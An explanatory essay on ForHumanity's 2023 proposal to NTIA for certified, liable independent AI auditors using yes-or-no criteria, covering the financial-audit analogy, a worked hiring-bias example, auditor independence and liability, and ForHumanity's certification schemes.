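# ForHumanity's proposal to NTIA for independent AI audits and certified auditors (2023)

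## What did NTIA ask in 2023, and who is ForHumanity?

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how to hold accountable the people who build and use artificial intelligence. ForHumanity, one of the respondents, is a small nonprofit that writes audit rules for AI systems. It proposed that independent, certified auditors examine AI systems, roughly as accountants examine a company's books, and be liable if they vouch for a system that breaks the rules. NTIA published its conclusions in March 2024.

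### The request for comment

A request for comment is a published set of questions that anyone may answer in writing. NTIA published its request on 13 April in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, under docket number NTIA-2023-0005. It contained 34 questions, and commenters could answer any number of them by 12 June. NTIA promised to use the replies in a report.

NTIA asked how a company could give outsiders reliable evidence that its AI system is legal, effective, ethical and safe, and which policies would help. The main options were audits, assessments and certifications. NTIA's questions covered what these checks are for, what models for them already exist, which companies and stages of development they should cover, what records an examiner needs, what the obstacles are, and what role government should play.

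Several of NTIA's questions bear directly on ForHumanity's proposal. In question 1, NTIA asked, among other things, whether accountability practices can have a meaningful effect without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk. It also asked which parts of the financial assurance system could serve as a model for AI (question 12), whether developers should release AI systems, especially riskier ones, with quality certifications (question 18), and what audits cost and who should pay for them (question 28).

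NTIA also sought views on ideas already in circulation, including mandatory audits, a definition of "independence" for outside auditors, and a certification for those auditors. ForHumanity was therefore proposing ideas that NTIA already knew about.

NTIA also pointed to existing laws that require audits. New York City's Law 144 requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms. The Federal Reserve had issued guidance in 2011 calling for objective, informed people to examine the models that banks rely on. But NTIA worried that a badly scoped audit could create a false sense of assurance, and it named a shortage of qualified auditors as one possible barrier.

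Four days after the deadline, NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 comments. Its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) puts the number at over 1,440. An NTIA employee read every comment. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves, and about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional role. Industry supplied some 48% of the institutional comments, advocacy nonprofits 37%, and academic and other research bodies 15%. On those figures, ForHumanity was one of perhaps 65 advocacy nonprofits that commented, if NTIA classed it as one.

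NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, but it cannot make binding rules on AI audits. It cannot order a company to submit to an audit, license auditors, or punish an auditor for a false report. At most, a commenter could persuade NTIA to recommend a policy, which would take effect only if Congress or another agency acted on it.

### Audits, assurance and certification

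Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP, 2023) told NTIA that people in the field speak of "audits" and "impact assessments" without much agreement on what either involves. NTIA had the same problem in its own notice. It observed that "assessment" often refers to a company's internal review, and "audit" to an external review at one point in time against accepted benchmarks, but added that insiders or outsiders may do either.

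By its final report, NTIA had settled on using "audit" only for independent evaluations. Goodman's glossary defines an AI audit as an evaluation of a system's performance or processes against transparent criteria. An audit should provide assurance, which is justified confidence that the system works as claimed and deserves trust in the setting where people use it.

An audit can be narrow or broad. Suppose a vendor says that its hiring software passes men and women at similar rates. A narrow audit checks only that claim. A broad one also tests whether the software can pick out good employees at all, regardless of what the vendor has said about it.

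It also matters who does the checking. A company can examine its own system (self-assessment), hire a second party under contract, or have an independent third party do the work. Payment alone doesn't separate the last two, because the accounting firm that audits a listed company also works under contract, for a fee, and still counts as independent.

ForHumanity had given its own answer two years earlier, in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency, which was then preparing a framework for managing AI risk. Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues (2021), in *Comments of ForHumanity*, named three things that set an audit apart from an assessment:

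- Certified practitioners carry it out.
- They apply rules that an independent third party has written, and not rules of the company's choosing.
- They work on the public's behalf, "over" the company and not for it. The auditor therefore bears the risk of giving false assurance, and may take nothing from the company beyond a market-rate fee for the audit.

In this view, an auditor may charge a client for an audit but may not also charge that client for advice on how to pass.

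"Certification" can mean an independent body's statement that an AI system has met set criteria (system certification) or a credential showing that a person is qualified to audit AI systems (auditor certification). Either can exist without the other, and ForHumanity works on both. NTIA's notice cited a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Institute, that already certified systems, and mentioned auditor certification as something policymakers might provide.

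### ForHumanity

Ryan Carrier founded ForHumanity in 2016, after 25 years in finance. According to ForHumanity's board page, he worked in the index business at Standard & Poor's, ran the investor products business at Macquarie, and worked on the emerging markets database of the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group. He then ran his own hedge fund, Nautical Capital, which used AI to manage money. He is both ForHumanity's executive director and the chairman of the board that oversees him.

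Carrier told the founding story in Pondering AI's *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, a podcast interview from after the 2024 US election. He was winding up the fund the same year that Microsoft's chatbot Tay began producing racist messages within a day of its release. He compared finance, where everything happens in the context of risk management, with a technology industry that preferred to move fast and break things. His sons were four and six, and he got scared enough to start a charity "with no money and no plan". He did have a mission statement, which was to examine the downside risks of AI and automation and reduce them where possible. He leaves the benefits to the people selling the products, who he thinks already cover them.

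Volunteers do most of the work. According to *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, the page that describes ForHumanity's main programme, anyone may join and then comment on the draft audit rules word by word. Members donate their time and text. A smaller group of volunteers called Fellows guides the discussions.

It is hard to say how many people are involved. Carrier and colleagues gave three figures in a single 2021 letter: over 400, over 450 (from 46 countries) and over 500. In the later podcast, Carrier spoke of 2,500 people from 98 countries. Anyone can join, so these figures probably reflect interest in the project more than the number of people who draft rules.

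Money is scarcer than members. The 2021 letter describes the organisation as "unfunded", and its tax return for 2024, which the website Siviq republishes, bears that out fairly well:

| Year | Gifts | Programme fees | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,450 | $17,000 | $30,450 |
| 2022 | $13,002 | $23,041 | $36,043 |
| 2023 | $70,000 | $25,124 | $95,124 |
| 2024 | $12,000 | $17,137 | $29,137 |

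In 2024 ForHumanity spent $63,369, more than twice what it took in. That included $40,000 in pay for Carrier, who reportedly worked 60 hours a week. The four other directors listed on the tax return received nothing. ForHumanity ended the year with $2,718 in cash.

Carrier and colleagues complain that the traditional standards bodies rely largely on industry funding. These accounts give no sign that ForHumanity receives much industry money, though the public return does not name the donors. But ForHumanity has a financial interest in its own proposal. It licenses its rules to auditors and to the consultants who prepare companies for audits, and it trains auditors, so a law that made audits compulsory could enlarge its market. That interest is still mostly hypothetical, since its fees come to about $17,000 a year.

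ForHumanity sorts the risks of AI into five areas: ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity. Privacy covers breaches and misuse of personal data, and bias includes skewed samples, poor labels and the designers' cognitive habits. Ethics includes failing to follow a proper code of ethics and failing to disclose or explain what a system does.

Trust is the broadest category. Carrier and colleagues use it to cover transparency, accountability, disclosure, explainability, control and safety. By safety they mean enough testing to establish that a system is valid and reliable, plus indicators that show when it drifts from its original purpose.

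### The financial audit model

ForHumanity took its model from finance, the field Carrier came from. Comparing AI audits to financial audits was popular in 2023. NTIA did so when announcing the comments, and its head, Alan Davidson, said that audits would have a role in AI as they do in financial accounting, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA wants ‘the whole lifecycle of accountability’ to assess AI systems*. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents the auditors of US public companies, sent NTIA a comment dated the last day of the comment period. PwC, one of the largest accounting firms, which sells audits, called financial reporting the "gold standard" for policymakers to look to.

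For a company listed on a US stock exchange, the system works like this.

1. A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), writes the accounting standards. These tell a company how to report its business, for example when it may count a sale as revenue. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, recognises them as the rules for listed companies.
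2. The company's managers prepare the accounts under those rules and certify them.
3. An independent accounting firm tests what the managers have certified, both the figures and the internal controls behind them, and publishes its opinion. The company pays, but the opinion is for investors.
4. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation, checks the checkers. It registers accounting firms, sets standards for how they audit, inspects their work, and investigates and punishes those that fall short.
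5. The SEC sits above both boards. It approves the PCAOB's rules, standards and budget.

In finance, companies must follow accounting standards, while their auditors must follow separate auditing standards, which cover matters such as how much evidence is enough. Discussions of AI audits often blur this distinction. An AI equivalent would need both criteria for the system and rules for the person examining it.

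The system developed gradually, usually after a disaster. In a passage Goodman quotes, PwC traces the first requirements for public companies to report and undergo audits to the 1929 stock market crash. Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act in 1934, but FASB wasn't created until 1973.

Companies had a legal duty to report their finances about four decades before FASB's standards arrived. Carrier reverses this order in the Pondering AI interview. He says that companies adopted financial rules voluntarily between 1973 and 1975, before the SEC made annual and quarterly reports compulsory, and he offers this as a precedent for voluntary AI audits. Companies may still adopt AI audits voluntarily, but the history of accounting is not good evidence that they will.

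The PCAOB is the newest piece, and it was created because the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and losses from its investors. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five biggest accounting firms and had also sold Enron consulting services. According to Carrier, Andersen advised Enron on moving risks and costs off its balance sheet and then told its own audit partners how to audit the result, which he calls grading your own homework.

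Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act put the PCAOB in charge of overseeing the accounting profession, which until then had largely regulated itself. It required managers to report on their companies' internal financial controls, and chief executives and chief financial officers to certify the accounts personally. It also barred accounting firms from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping and designing financial information systems, to the companies they audit. ForHumanity applies the same logic in its rule that nobody may both prepare a company for an AI audit and carry out that audit.

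Carrier and colleagues are optimistic in concluding from the episode that even fraud comes to light eventually, "as Enron and Worldcom proved". Andersen had approved Enron's accounts for years, and investors learned the truth as their money disappeared. Enron better supports the narrower claim that audits fail when the auditor has other business with the client and no outside body inspects the auditor's work.

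The comparison with financial auditing is weakest at the first step, setting standards. Financial auditors can rely on a fairly uniform set. In its Federal Register notice, NTIA contrasted this with reporting on companies' environmental and social conduct, where standards vary widely. It expected AI standards to be similarly mixed for some time, and warned that agreed standards might be impossible to create for some features of trustworthy AI. An auditor deciding whether a system is "fair" has no equivalent of FASB to rely on. In its 2021 letter, ForHumanity planned to write the criteria itself and submit them to governments for approval, which would put a volunteer organisation with five-figure revenues in roughly FASB's position.

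## What did ForHumanity ask for?

In its comment to NTIA, ForHumanity also asked for oversight of the certified and liable auditors it proposed, and for audits that consist, as far as possible, of yes-or-no questions.

Goodman is the source for what the comment contained. Her report for NTIA quotes a few of its phrases, cites four of its pages, and attributes these positions to ForHumanity:

- Certified auditors should be liable for "false assurance of compliance", that is, for stating that a system met the criteria when it did not.
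- They should be "qualified to provide expert-level service" and keep to a code of ethics.
- They should have robust systems for protecting the integrity and confidentiality of their audits, as well as their own independence.
- Independence should mean what it means for financial auditors under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and someone should oversee the auditors.
- If auditors can be liable, audits should keep as close as possible to yes-or-no questions.
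- Drug regulation offers lessons, because drug makers must produce evidence from trials and disclose the remaining risks as side effects.

ForHumanity's reasoning is easier to follow in its 2021 letter to NIST, where Carrier and colleagues describe a similar scheme at length. But the letter is not a substitute for the comment to NTIA.

Several other commenters supported parts of this proposal. The Center for Audit Quality recommended that some organisations periodically obtain independent assurance that they comply with AI safety standards, and compared this to Sarbanes-Oxley. According to Goodman, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership also wanted to adopt the Act's definition of independence, and the American Institute of CPAs, which represents accountants, called for licences, ethical standards and inspections. ForHumanity went further by linking the auditor's liability to the wording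 of the audit questions.

Goodman's citations don't show whether ForHumanity asked NTIA to make audits mandatory. In 2021, Carrier and colleagues thought a comprehensive mandate might come only from the SEC or an equivalent authority over large companies, and they expected piecemeal laws and sporadic mandates in the meantime.

### Why liability calls for yes-or-no criteria

An auditor who loses nothing by approving a bad system has little reason to examine it closely, especially when the client is paying. Liability gives the auditor a reason, and Carrier and colleagues consider accepting that risk an essential part of the service.

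But to hold an auditor liable for a false statement, someone has to show that it was false. That is hard if the auditor has only said that a system is "fair" or "responsible". It is much easier if the auditor has said that the system met a binary criterion, which is a specific requirement that a system either meets or doesn't.

Someone other than the auditor also has to write the criteria. Otherwise an auditor could escape liability by choosing criteria that every client already meets, and its statements would all be true but worthless to the public. The same problem arises if the client writes the criteria.

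Carrier and colleagues also predict that an auditor who faces a vague criterion will be uncertain and therefore answer "non-compliant". This makes sense if wrongly passing a system has serious consequences for the auditor and wrongly failing one has none. Vague rules would then hurt careful companies as well as careless ones, giving the careful ones a reason to want precise rules. The prediction also assumes that a company can't switch to a less cautious auditor.

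ForHumanity's argument is partly persuasive, but financial auditors can be held liable without purely binary criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) explains that a financial auditor gives an opinion on whether accounts are free from *material* misstatement. Deciding what is material takes judgement. Investors can still sue, and a court can ask whether the auditor followed the profession's standards with reasonable care. Binary criteria make such a case cheaper to prove and let an auditor estimate its legal exposure in advance, which is a considerable advantage for a new profession with few standards of its own.

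Carrier and colleagues say that auditors must "wear the risk" of false assurance, but they do not say who could sue an auditor, for how much, or whether an auditor would be liable if a client deceived it with doctored data. The last question matters because an auditor can easily check a client's arithmetic but may have no practical way of discovering that the client deleted some records before handing over the rest.

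### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company uses software to decide which job applicants get an interview. The software selects 40 of the 100 men who apply and 30 of the 100 women, so the selection rates are 40% and 30%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

If the criterion requires a ratio of at least 0.80, the software fails. An auditor who certifies it anyway has made a false statement, and anyone with the four numbers can prove this by calculating the ratio.

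Now suppose the criterion is that "bias is adequately mitigated". One auditor passes the software because last year's ratio was 0.60 and the company has worked hard to improve it. Another fails it because the ratio is still only 0.75, with women getting three interviews for every four that go to men. Neither judgment is plainly false. A rejected applicant who sued the first auditor would have to persuade a court that no competent auditor could call 0.75 adequate, and the auditor would bring an expert to say the opposite.

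The binary criterion settles whether the software reached 0.80. It doesn't settle whether 0.80 is the right threshold. The number is a familiar one, since US federal guidelines on employee selection use four-fifths as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. But a rule of thumb for deciding where to look harder isn't necessarily a good pass mark. Small changes to the invented case show how much rides on the drafting:

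| Case | Men selected (of 100) | Women selected (of 100) | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | Fail |
| Two more women get interviews | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Three fewer men get interviews | 37 | 30 | 0.81 | Pass |
| The auditor counts job offers | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | Pass |

In the third case, the company passes without interviewing any more women. In the fourth, the software is the same, but the auditor counts a later stage of hiring. Real audits involve similar choices, so an expert has to decide what goes into the calculation even though it is binary. Lam and colleagues require a company to justify its definition of a positive outcome, and they expect the auditor to judge whether, for example, interview rates or hiring rates are the better basis.

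The criterion also doesn't account for sample size. With 100 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time, by a standard statistical test, even if the software treated men and women identically. With 1,000 of each and the same rates, chance would almost never produce it, but the result is "fail" in both cases. A drafter could also require statistical significance, as Lam and colleagues do, but then someone has to choose that threshold too.

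A criterion can also be binary and still demand very little. New York City's law on hiring tools requires companies to publish ratios of this kind, but as Lam and colleagues point out, it doesn't require the tool to pass the audit. The company in the invented case could comply with the New York law even if its software had a ratio of 0.75, as long as it had a recent audit and published a summary of the results, and an auditor could truthfully confirm that it complied.

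So the person who writes the criterion holds much of the power, but ForHumanity's liability rule doesn't apply to that person. If a threshold of 0.80 is too lenient, software may discriminate against applicants even though an honest auditor has correctly passed it. In the 2021 letter, ForHumanity's safeguard is to submit its criteria to governments for approval, which at least makes a public authority answerable for the threshold.

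An approved drug can still have side effects, which its maker has to disclose. Similarly, Carrier and colleagues want companies to reduce risks as far as they can and then disclose what remains, called the residual risk. For example, software that passes at 0.81 still selects women at about four-fifths the rate of men. A statement of residual risk would disclose that gap, which a "pass" alone would conceal.

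### Auditors who depend on their clients

ForHumanity wanted to borrow its definition of independence from Sarbanes-Oxley. But a definition can only cover formal ties, and some commenters doubted that this was enough. Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute, warned in its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023) that even formally independent auditors can come to depend on a good reputation with industry, or with industry-friendly regulators, and soften their findings as a result. Goodman summarises the worry as capture by "those who pay", but Data & Society's version is broader, since it includes auditors who have no other tie to their present client but want to attract the next one.

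All of these comments were due on the same day, so ForHumanity was not replying to them, but its 2021 letter addresses some of the same issues. Its limit on fees and its ban on auditing companies the auditor has advised address the conflict of interest that compromised Enron's auditor. But auditors would still earn a fee for the audit, so they would still want to be hired again.

Evidence from practice supports Data & Society. Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, a company that has audited hiring tools under the New York law since 2022. One of them, Shea Brown, has also written about AI audits with Carrier. They report that little or nothing prevents auditors from making their audits as easy as possible to pass in order to win business. Clients can look for the auditor most likely to approve them, a practice known as "opinion shopping". An audit firm that adopts stricter independence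 rules than the law requires therefore risks losing business. Lam and colleagues have an interest in saying so, since they compete with lenient firms, but they also make their living from audits and would have little reason to invent a weakness in them.

Binary criteria should make opinion shopping less useful, because two auditors who apply the same 0.80 threshold to the same four numbers must reach the same result. A client can still look for an auditor who will count job offers when counting interviews would reveal more, so the benefit depends on how much the criteria leave undefined.

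Liability should help too, but only if somebody finds out that the auditor was wrong. A rejected applicant sees neither the selection rates nor the auditor's working papers. Lam and colleagues say that most AI audits produce no public results, often because the client insists on confidentiality. ForHumanity's request that auditors keep their audits confidential could make errors even harder to detect. An inspector with the power to open the auditor's files, as the PCAOB has in finance, could help, and ForHumanity did ask for oversight. Lam and colleagues also propose publishing whether the system met each criterion. Without at least one of these measures, auditors would have little reason to fear liability.

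Data & Society proposed changing who pays, through alternative funding for audits or a pool of shared resources. ForHumanity's 2021 rules don't seem to exclude this, since a market-rate fee could come from a common fund instead of the client. Changing who pays would also address the problem more directly than the Sarbanes-Oxley definition, because companies still pay their own auditors under that Act.

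### Liability for unforeseen risks

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, objected to placing too much legal liability on auditors. In a passage that Goodman quotes, it told NTIA that giving auditors absolute liability would "erroneously presuppose their capability to audit for novel risks". It wanted developers, deployers and auditors to share liability so that all three had a reason to be careful.

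Whether this conflicts with ForHumanity's proposal depends on what the auditor vouches for. On a narrow reading, the auditor vouches only that the system met the written criteria. If the hypothetical hiring software turned out to penalise applicants with a regional accent, and no criterion mentioned accents, the auditor would have given no false assurance about them. It would therefore not be liable, and The Future Society's objection would not apply.

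Carrier and colleagues sometimes claim more for an audit than that. They write in their letter that an auditor who applies proper criteria can "assure the public that maximum risk mitigations have been conducted". An auditor who promised this would be vouching that the company could have done nothing more, even against dangers nobody had thought of. The objection applies fully to such a promise. ForHumanity would do better to keep to the narrow version, even though it is less comforting to the public.

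The narrow version leaves open who is responsible for harm that the criteria missed. The 2021 letter partly addresses this. ForHumanity's scheme requires a company to set up committees on algorithmic risk and ethics, which the board makes "culpable" for systemic failure, with liability at the level of the chief executive. This resembles the shared responsibility that The Future Society asked for. But an audit scheme can't create legal liability towards the public on its own, so a legislature or a court would have to do that.

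The Future Society also warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an audit to use the result later to avoid blame. Binary criteria could encourage this, since an unbroken list of passes looks impressive in court. Disclosing residual risk might make it worse. Carrier and colleagues hope that disclosure will lead to "informed acceptance of consequences" when a remaining risk comes true, but a company's lawyers could argue that the public had been warned. The drug comparison is weaker here, because a patient can usually read about the side effects and decline the drug, whereas a job applicant may not know that software is screening the applications.

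Other commenters wanted to protect auditors from liability. Mozilla's Open Source Audit Tooling project sought legal safe harbours for outside auditors whose clients or targets might retaliate against an unfavourable report. ACT-IAC, a government and technology industry group, supported liability waivers for external auditors. Mozilla's request is compatible with ForHumanity's, since the law could punish auditors who falsely pass a system and still protect those who honestly report a failure. A general waiver would conflict with ForHumanity's request because it would remove the penalty that ForHumanity's design relies on.

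### What a yes or no leaves out

Goodman contrasts ForHumanity's yes-or-no audits with a "multi-factored analysis" that weighs several considerations together, which evaluators may need where no agreed standards exist. Her example comes from Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, which told NTIA that human rights impact assessments must respond to their context and involve the people a system may affect. The security firm Trail of Bits (2023) similarly argued that there can be no accountability for AI without a defined context. A ratio of 0.80 might be tolerable in software that suggests job advertisements but alarming in software that rations medical care.

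ForHumanity can reply that it accounts for context when it writes the criteria. Carrier and colleagues say that their criteria vary by jurisdiction and type of system. They also concede that balancing protection against the benefits of AI is "not simply Boolean" and involves trade-offs. On this approach, the drafters weigh those trade-offs in advance, so the auditor can answer each question without weighing them.

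ForHumanity's other method is to make the company weigh the risks itself. Under the 2021 scheme, a company must analyse the risks of each system that affects people, estimate how severe and likely the harms are, and include the views of diverse stakeholders. The auditor can then check whether the company did this and documented it, which is close to a yes-or-no question. However, a company can still reach a bad conclusion after consulting everyone and documenting the process properly.

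Auditors can try to close that gap by also asking about quality, but this reintroduces judgement. For example, one of Lam and colleagues' New York criteria requires the company to have completed a risk assessment, which is easy to check. Another requires the assessment to demonstrate "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", and two competent auditors could disagree about what is appropriate. ForHumanity's 2021 list of requirements raises the same difficulty by including "contextually sufficient" accuracy. Lam and colleagues want criteria that permit an unambiguous opinion, yet they call critical judgement a fundamental feature of their method and want auditors to be trained in it.

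The final verdict doesn't have to be binary either. By their account, financial auditors choose among four types of opinion, including a refusal to give one, and auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act can answer "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". ForHumanity could keep yes-or-no answers for individual criteria and still allow a more informative overall result.

Data & Society made a more basic objection, that checklists and closed-ended questionnaires don't engage with a system's effects in the world and so tend to miss new kinds of harm. It wanted people to be able to identify and describe for themselves the harm they experience. It still saw a use for both audits, which test a system against a claim or standard, and impact assessments, which study what the system does to people and communities.

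That division of labour suits ForHumanity's proposal better than its grander claims do. A yes-or-no audit is a good way to check whether a company has followed a known rule, but a poor way to discover that a rule is missing. Carrier and colleagues seem to accept part of this, since they favour testing AI systems after release, but they leave most of that testing out of their audit criteria.

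## How do ForHumanity's audit schemes work, and who has used them?

ForHumanity's programme, Independent Audit of AI Systems, is a set of certification schemes. Each scheme sets out audit criteria for a particular law or subject, such as data protection or hiring tools, and rules on who may audit and who may issue certificates.

According to ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023), ForHumanity writes the audit criteria and certifies the auditors. Other organisations carry out the audits, and ForHumanity is supposed to stay independent of them. Goodman describes ForHumanity differently in NTIA's report, writing that it "provides AI audit services".

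### Drafting and approval

Volunteers comment on a draft in public and try to win support for the changes they want. ForHumanity considers the suggestions and makes changes "on an as-needed basis" until it declares the audit "locked". The executive director can exclude a volunteer, who may then appeal to the executive director or the board. Carrier is the executive director and chairs the board, so he keeps a good deal of control over an otherwise open process.

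He also handles complaints about finished criteria. A company or audit firm that objects to a criterion can appeal to ForHumanity's executives, and the executive director may ask a small committee of Fellows to review the appeal. ForHumanity weighs what is best for humanity, what most helps the company reduce its risks, and what most helps the audit firm reduce the risk it takes by giving assurance. The last is an odd goal for a system that relies on auditors having something to lose. Reducing the audit firm's risk could lead to clearer criteria, which would do no harm, but it could also justify easier ones.

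Every criterion uses one of three verbs, which determine what a company must show in order to pass:

| Verb | Meaning | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Shall | Requirement | Evidence that it complied |
| Should | Recommendation | Evidence that it complied, or a written explanation of why it accepted the risk |
| May | Free choice | A record of its choice, with the pros and cons |

A company can therefore pass a "should" criterion either by taking a precaution or by explaining why it didn't. The auditor still answers yes or no, but the certificate doesn't show which the company did.

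ForHumanity offers its criteria to the government or regulator responsible for the relevant law. If a regulator approves them, only that regulator can change them. If no government or regulator approves them, ForHumanity sets when a new version takes effect.

ForHumanity follows local law even when that law conflicts with its own values. It supports gender equality, for example, but will leave it out of the criteria for a country that doesn't recognise the principle. ForHumanity intends this to leave moral questions to governments, but it also means that a certificate from one country may guarantee much less than one from another.

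### Some actual criteria

The manual reproduces one requirement from ForHumanity's scheme for the UK GDPR, the United Kingdom's main data protection law. A company that uses an outside data processor's AI component must document that the component has a separate certificate of its own. Which certificate it needs depends on how the supplier built the component:

- If the supplier used the personal data of people in the UK, it needs a certificate under the scheme for organisations that control data.
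- If it used no such data, it needs one under the scheme for standalone processors.
- If it built the component with or for the company, it needs one under the scheme for integrated processors.

An auditor can check this easily, since the supplier either has the right certificate or doesn't. But the rule is demanding, because a hospital that sends patient records to an outside firm's diagnostic model couldn't earn a certificate until that firm had also been audited. Early customers would struggle to comply, because few of their suppliers would have certificates.

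Other requirements concern how a company governs itself. A smaller company can replace its algorithmic risk or ethics committee with one senior officer. The board, the chief executive and that officer must sign a letter listing the duties, and the audit report must include a note that the arrangement is riskier. Staff who design AI systems need at least two or three hours of awareness training a year, on subjects such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too easily.

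Some criteria are less clear-cut than ForHumanity's description suggests. Many refer to "Relevant Legal Frameworks" without naming a law, so that ForHumanity needn't rewrite them whenever the law changes. Someone then has to decide which laws apply, and lawyers may disagree.

### From preparation to certificate

Under the manual, an employer that wanted a certificate for its hiring software would go through these steps:

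1. The employer may hire an adviser, which ForHumanity calls a pre-audit service provider. The adviser works privately for the employer, guarantees nothing, and isn't liable if the employer fails.
2. The employer hires a different firm, the certification body, to do the audit. This firm needs a licence from ForHumanity and, where the country requires it, accreditation from a national body. The contract states exactly which system the audit covers.
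3. The audit firm writes a plan that lists the evidence it expects, and confirms the scope at an opening meeting.
4. The employer supplies the evidence, and the firm's certified auditors compare it with each criterion.
5. The firm issues either a certificate or a letter of non-compliance. A partial certificate isn't available. The employer also receives a report, which lists the deficiencies if it failed.
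6. The certificate lasts 12 months. The firm can withdraw it sooner, for example after fraud, a data breach or a successful lawsuit about the system.

The employer chooses where the audited system begins and ends. It must diagram how data flows through the system, justify what it leaves out, and describe the scope without misleading the public. Even so, the auditor examines only what the contract covers.

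The manual lists six kinds of evidence. Five are documents or records: contracts, correspondence, internal logs, procedure manuals and public disclosures. The sixth is physical testing, which can mean watching staff restore a system from a backup or inspecting network traffic to confirm that the company encrypts it, though it can also mean reading the records of a past event.

The company has to show detailed procedures that it actually follows, not just a general policy statement. To show how it made a decision, it can produce minutes of the debate, an account of the trade-offs and a statement of the residual risk it accepted. These records are good evidence that people thought about a problem, but weaker evidence that the software works well.

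The employer pays the adviser and the audit firm, which both pay ForHumanity licence fees when they use its criteria commercially. Trainee auditors also pay ForHumanity for their certification. Because ForHumanity inspects a selection of audit reports and working papers, it earns money from the firms whose work it checks. This conflict of interest is milder than the one auditors have with their clients. National accreditation bodies would provide a second check, but only in countries where they agree to do so.

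The manual also bars a firm from advising and auditing the same client within 12 months, which seems to allow it to advise in one year and audit in the next. Another passage of the manual states the rule without a time limit, as Carrier and colleagues did in 2021. Advisers and audit firms may not send each other clients "excessively", a word that would be hard to turn into a yes-or-no criterion.

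### Becoming a certified auditor

A ForHumanity Certified Auditor must pass a foundations course and at least one course on a specific scheme. In 2023 ForHumanity offered courses on data protection, the UK's code for online services that children use, disability inclusion and accessibility, New York City's bias audit, and the EU AI Act.

Students watch recorded lectures online, each with a quiz, usually of ten questions. Those who score 70% on the quizzes can take a supervised, closed-book exam, which ForHumanity holds on most Fridays. ForHumanity's *Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS)* page lists the foundations course as costing €120 and lasting two days, but much of the page is placeholder Latin, so those figures may be placeholders too.

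ForHumanity suggested in 2023 that it might later require certified auditors to have a degree and serve an apprenticeship. Until it does, someone can apparently become certified without ever having taken part in an audit. The exam can test whether a person knows the criteria and the audit process, but not whether they would notice a client's doctored spreadsheet, which takes practice.

Certified auditors also agree to continue their education and follow a code of ethics. The code covers professional conduct and risks to things like human rights, equality and access to services. ForHumanity's ethics committee drafts it and, according to ForHumanity's *Code of Ethics* page, updates it every year.

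It isn't clear how many people hold the credential, and ForHumanity's certifications page gives no total. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (July 2026) reports over 3,200 contributors, up from over 1,500 in the 2023 manual. However, contributors don't have to pass any exam.

ForHumanity developed its certificate in disability inclusion and accessibility with the Partnership on Employment and Accessible Technology, which the US Department of Labor funds. According to the manual, statistical methods can treat disabled people as outliers and exclude them, and some people can't use a system at all because of its design. An auditor who only compares selection rates would miss a candidate who couldn't finish the online test.

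### Submissions, approvals and completed audits

By September 2021 ForHumanity had submitted its data protection scheme to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Carrier and colleagues reported this in a letter, where they also wrote that ForHumanity was training people on "all of our government approved audit criteria". Calling the criteria approved was premature, at least for the UK scheme. Two years later, the manual still described the ICO's approval as a future event and government approval of criteria as the ideal.

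ForHumanity has kept publishing schemes. Its *Projects* page lists two for use anywhere in the world, CORE Provider and CORE Deployer, which cover an organisation's governance of AI. In January 2026 it issued the *EU Automated Employment Decision Tool Use Case List 2026*, part of a scheme for hiring tools under the EU AI Act. But anyone can publish criteria for a law, and publishing them doesn't give them legal force.

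Demand in Europe may also be slow to develop. The Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, but it generally lets their makers assess their own compliance. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

ForHumanity's manual, its certifications page and its page for the New York scheme mention no completed certification of an AI system. Some may exist, since the manual requires a public report only where the law requires one. But the programme's purpose is public trust, and a certificate does little for that if nobody outside the certified company can find it.

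There is better evidence that auditors use the personal credential. BABL AI, the audit company where Lam and colleagues work, states that its auditors are ForHumanity Certified Auditors for the New York bias audit (*Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the UK government's website). They also follow ForHumanity's code of ethics. But BABL AI issues its own audit opinions, so these audits are not ForHumanity certifications.

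### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, is the closest thing to a real-world test of ForHumanity's ideas. It requires a yearly bias audit of hiring tools, in which an independent auditor calculates selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must also tell candidates that they use such a tool.

The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. The rules don't require auditors to have any training or credential, and they leave much of the method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the auditor largely decides how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

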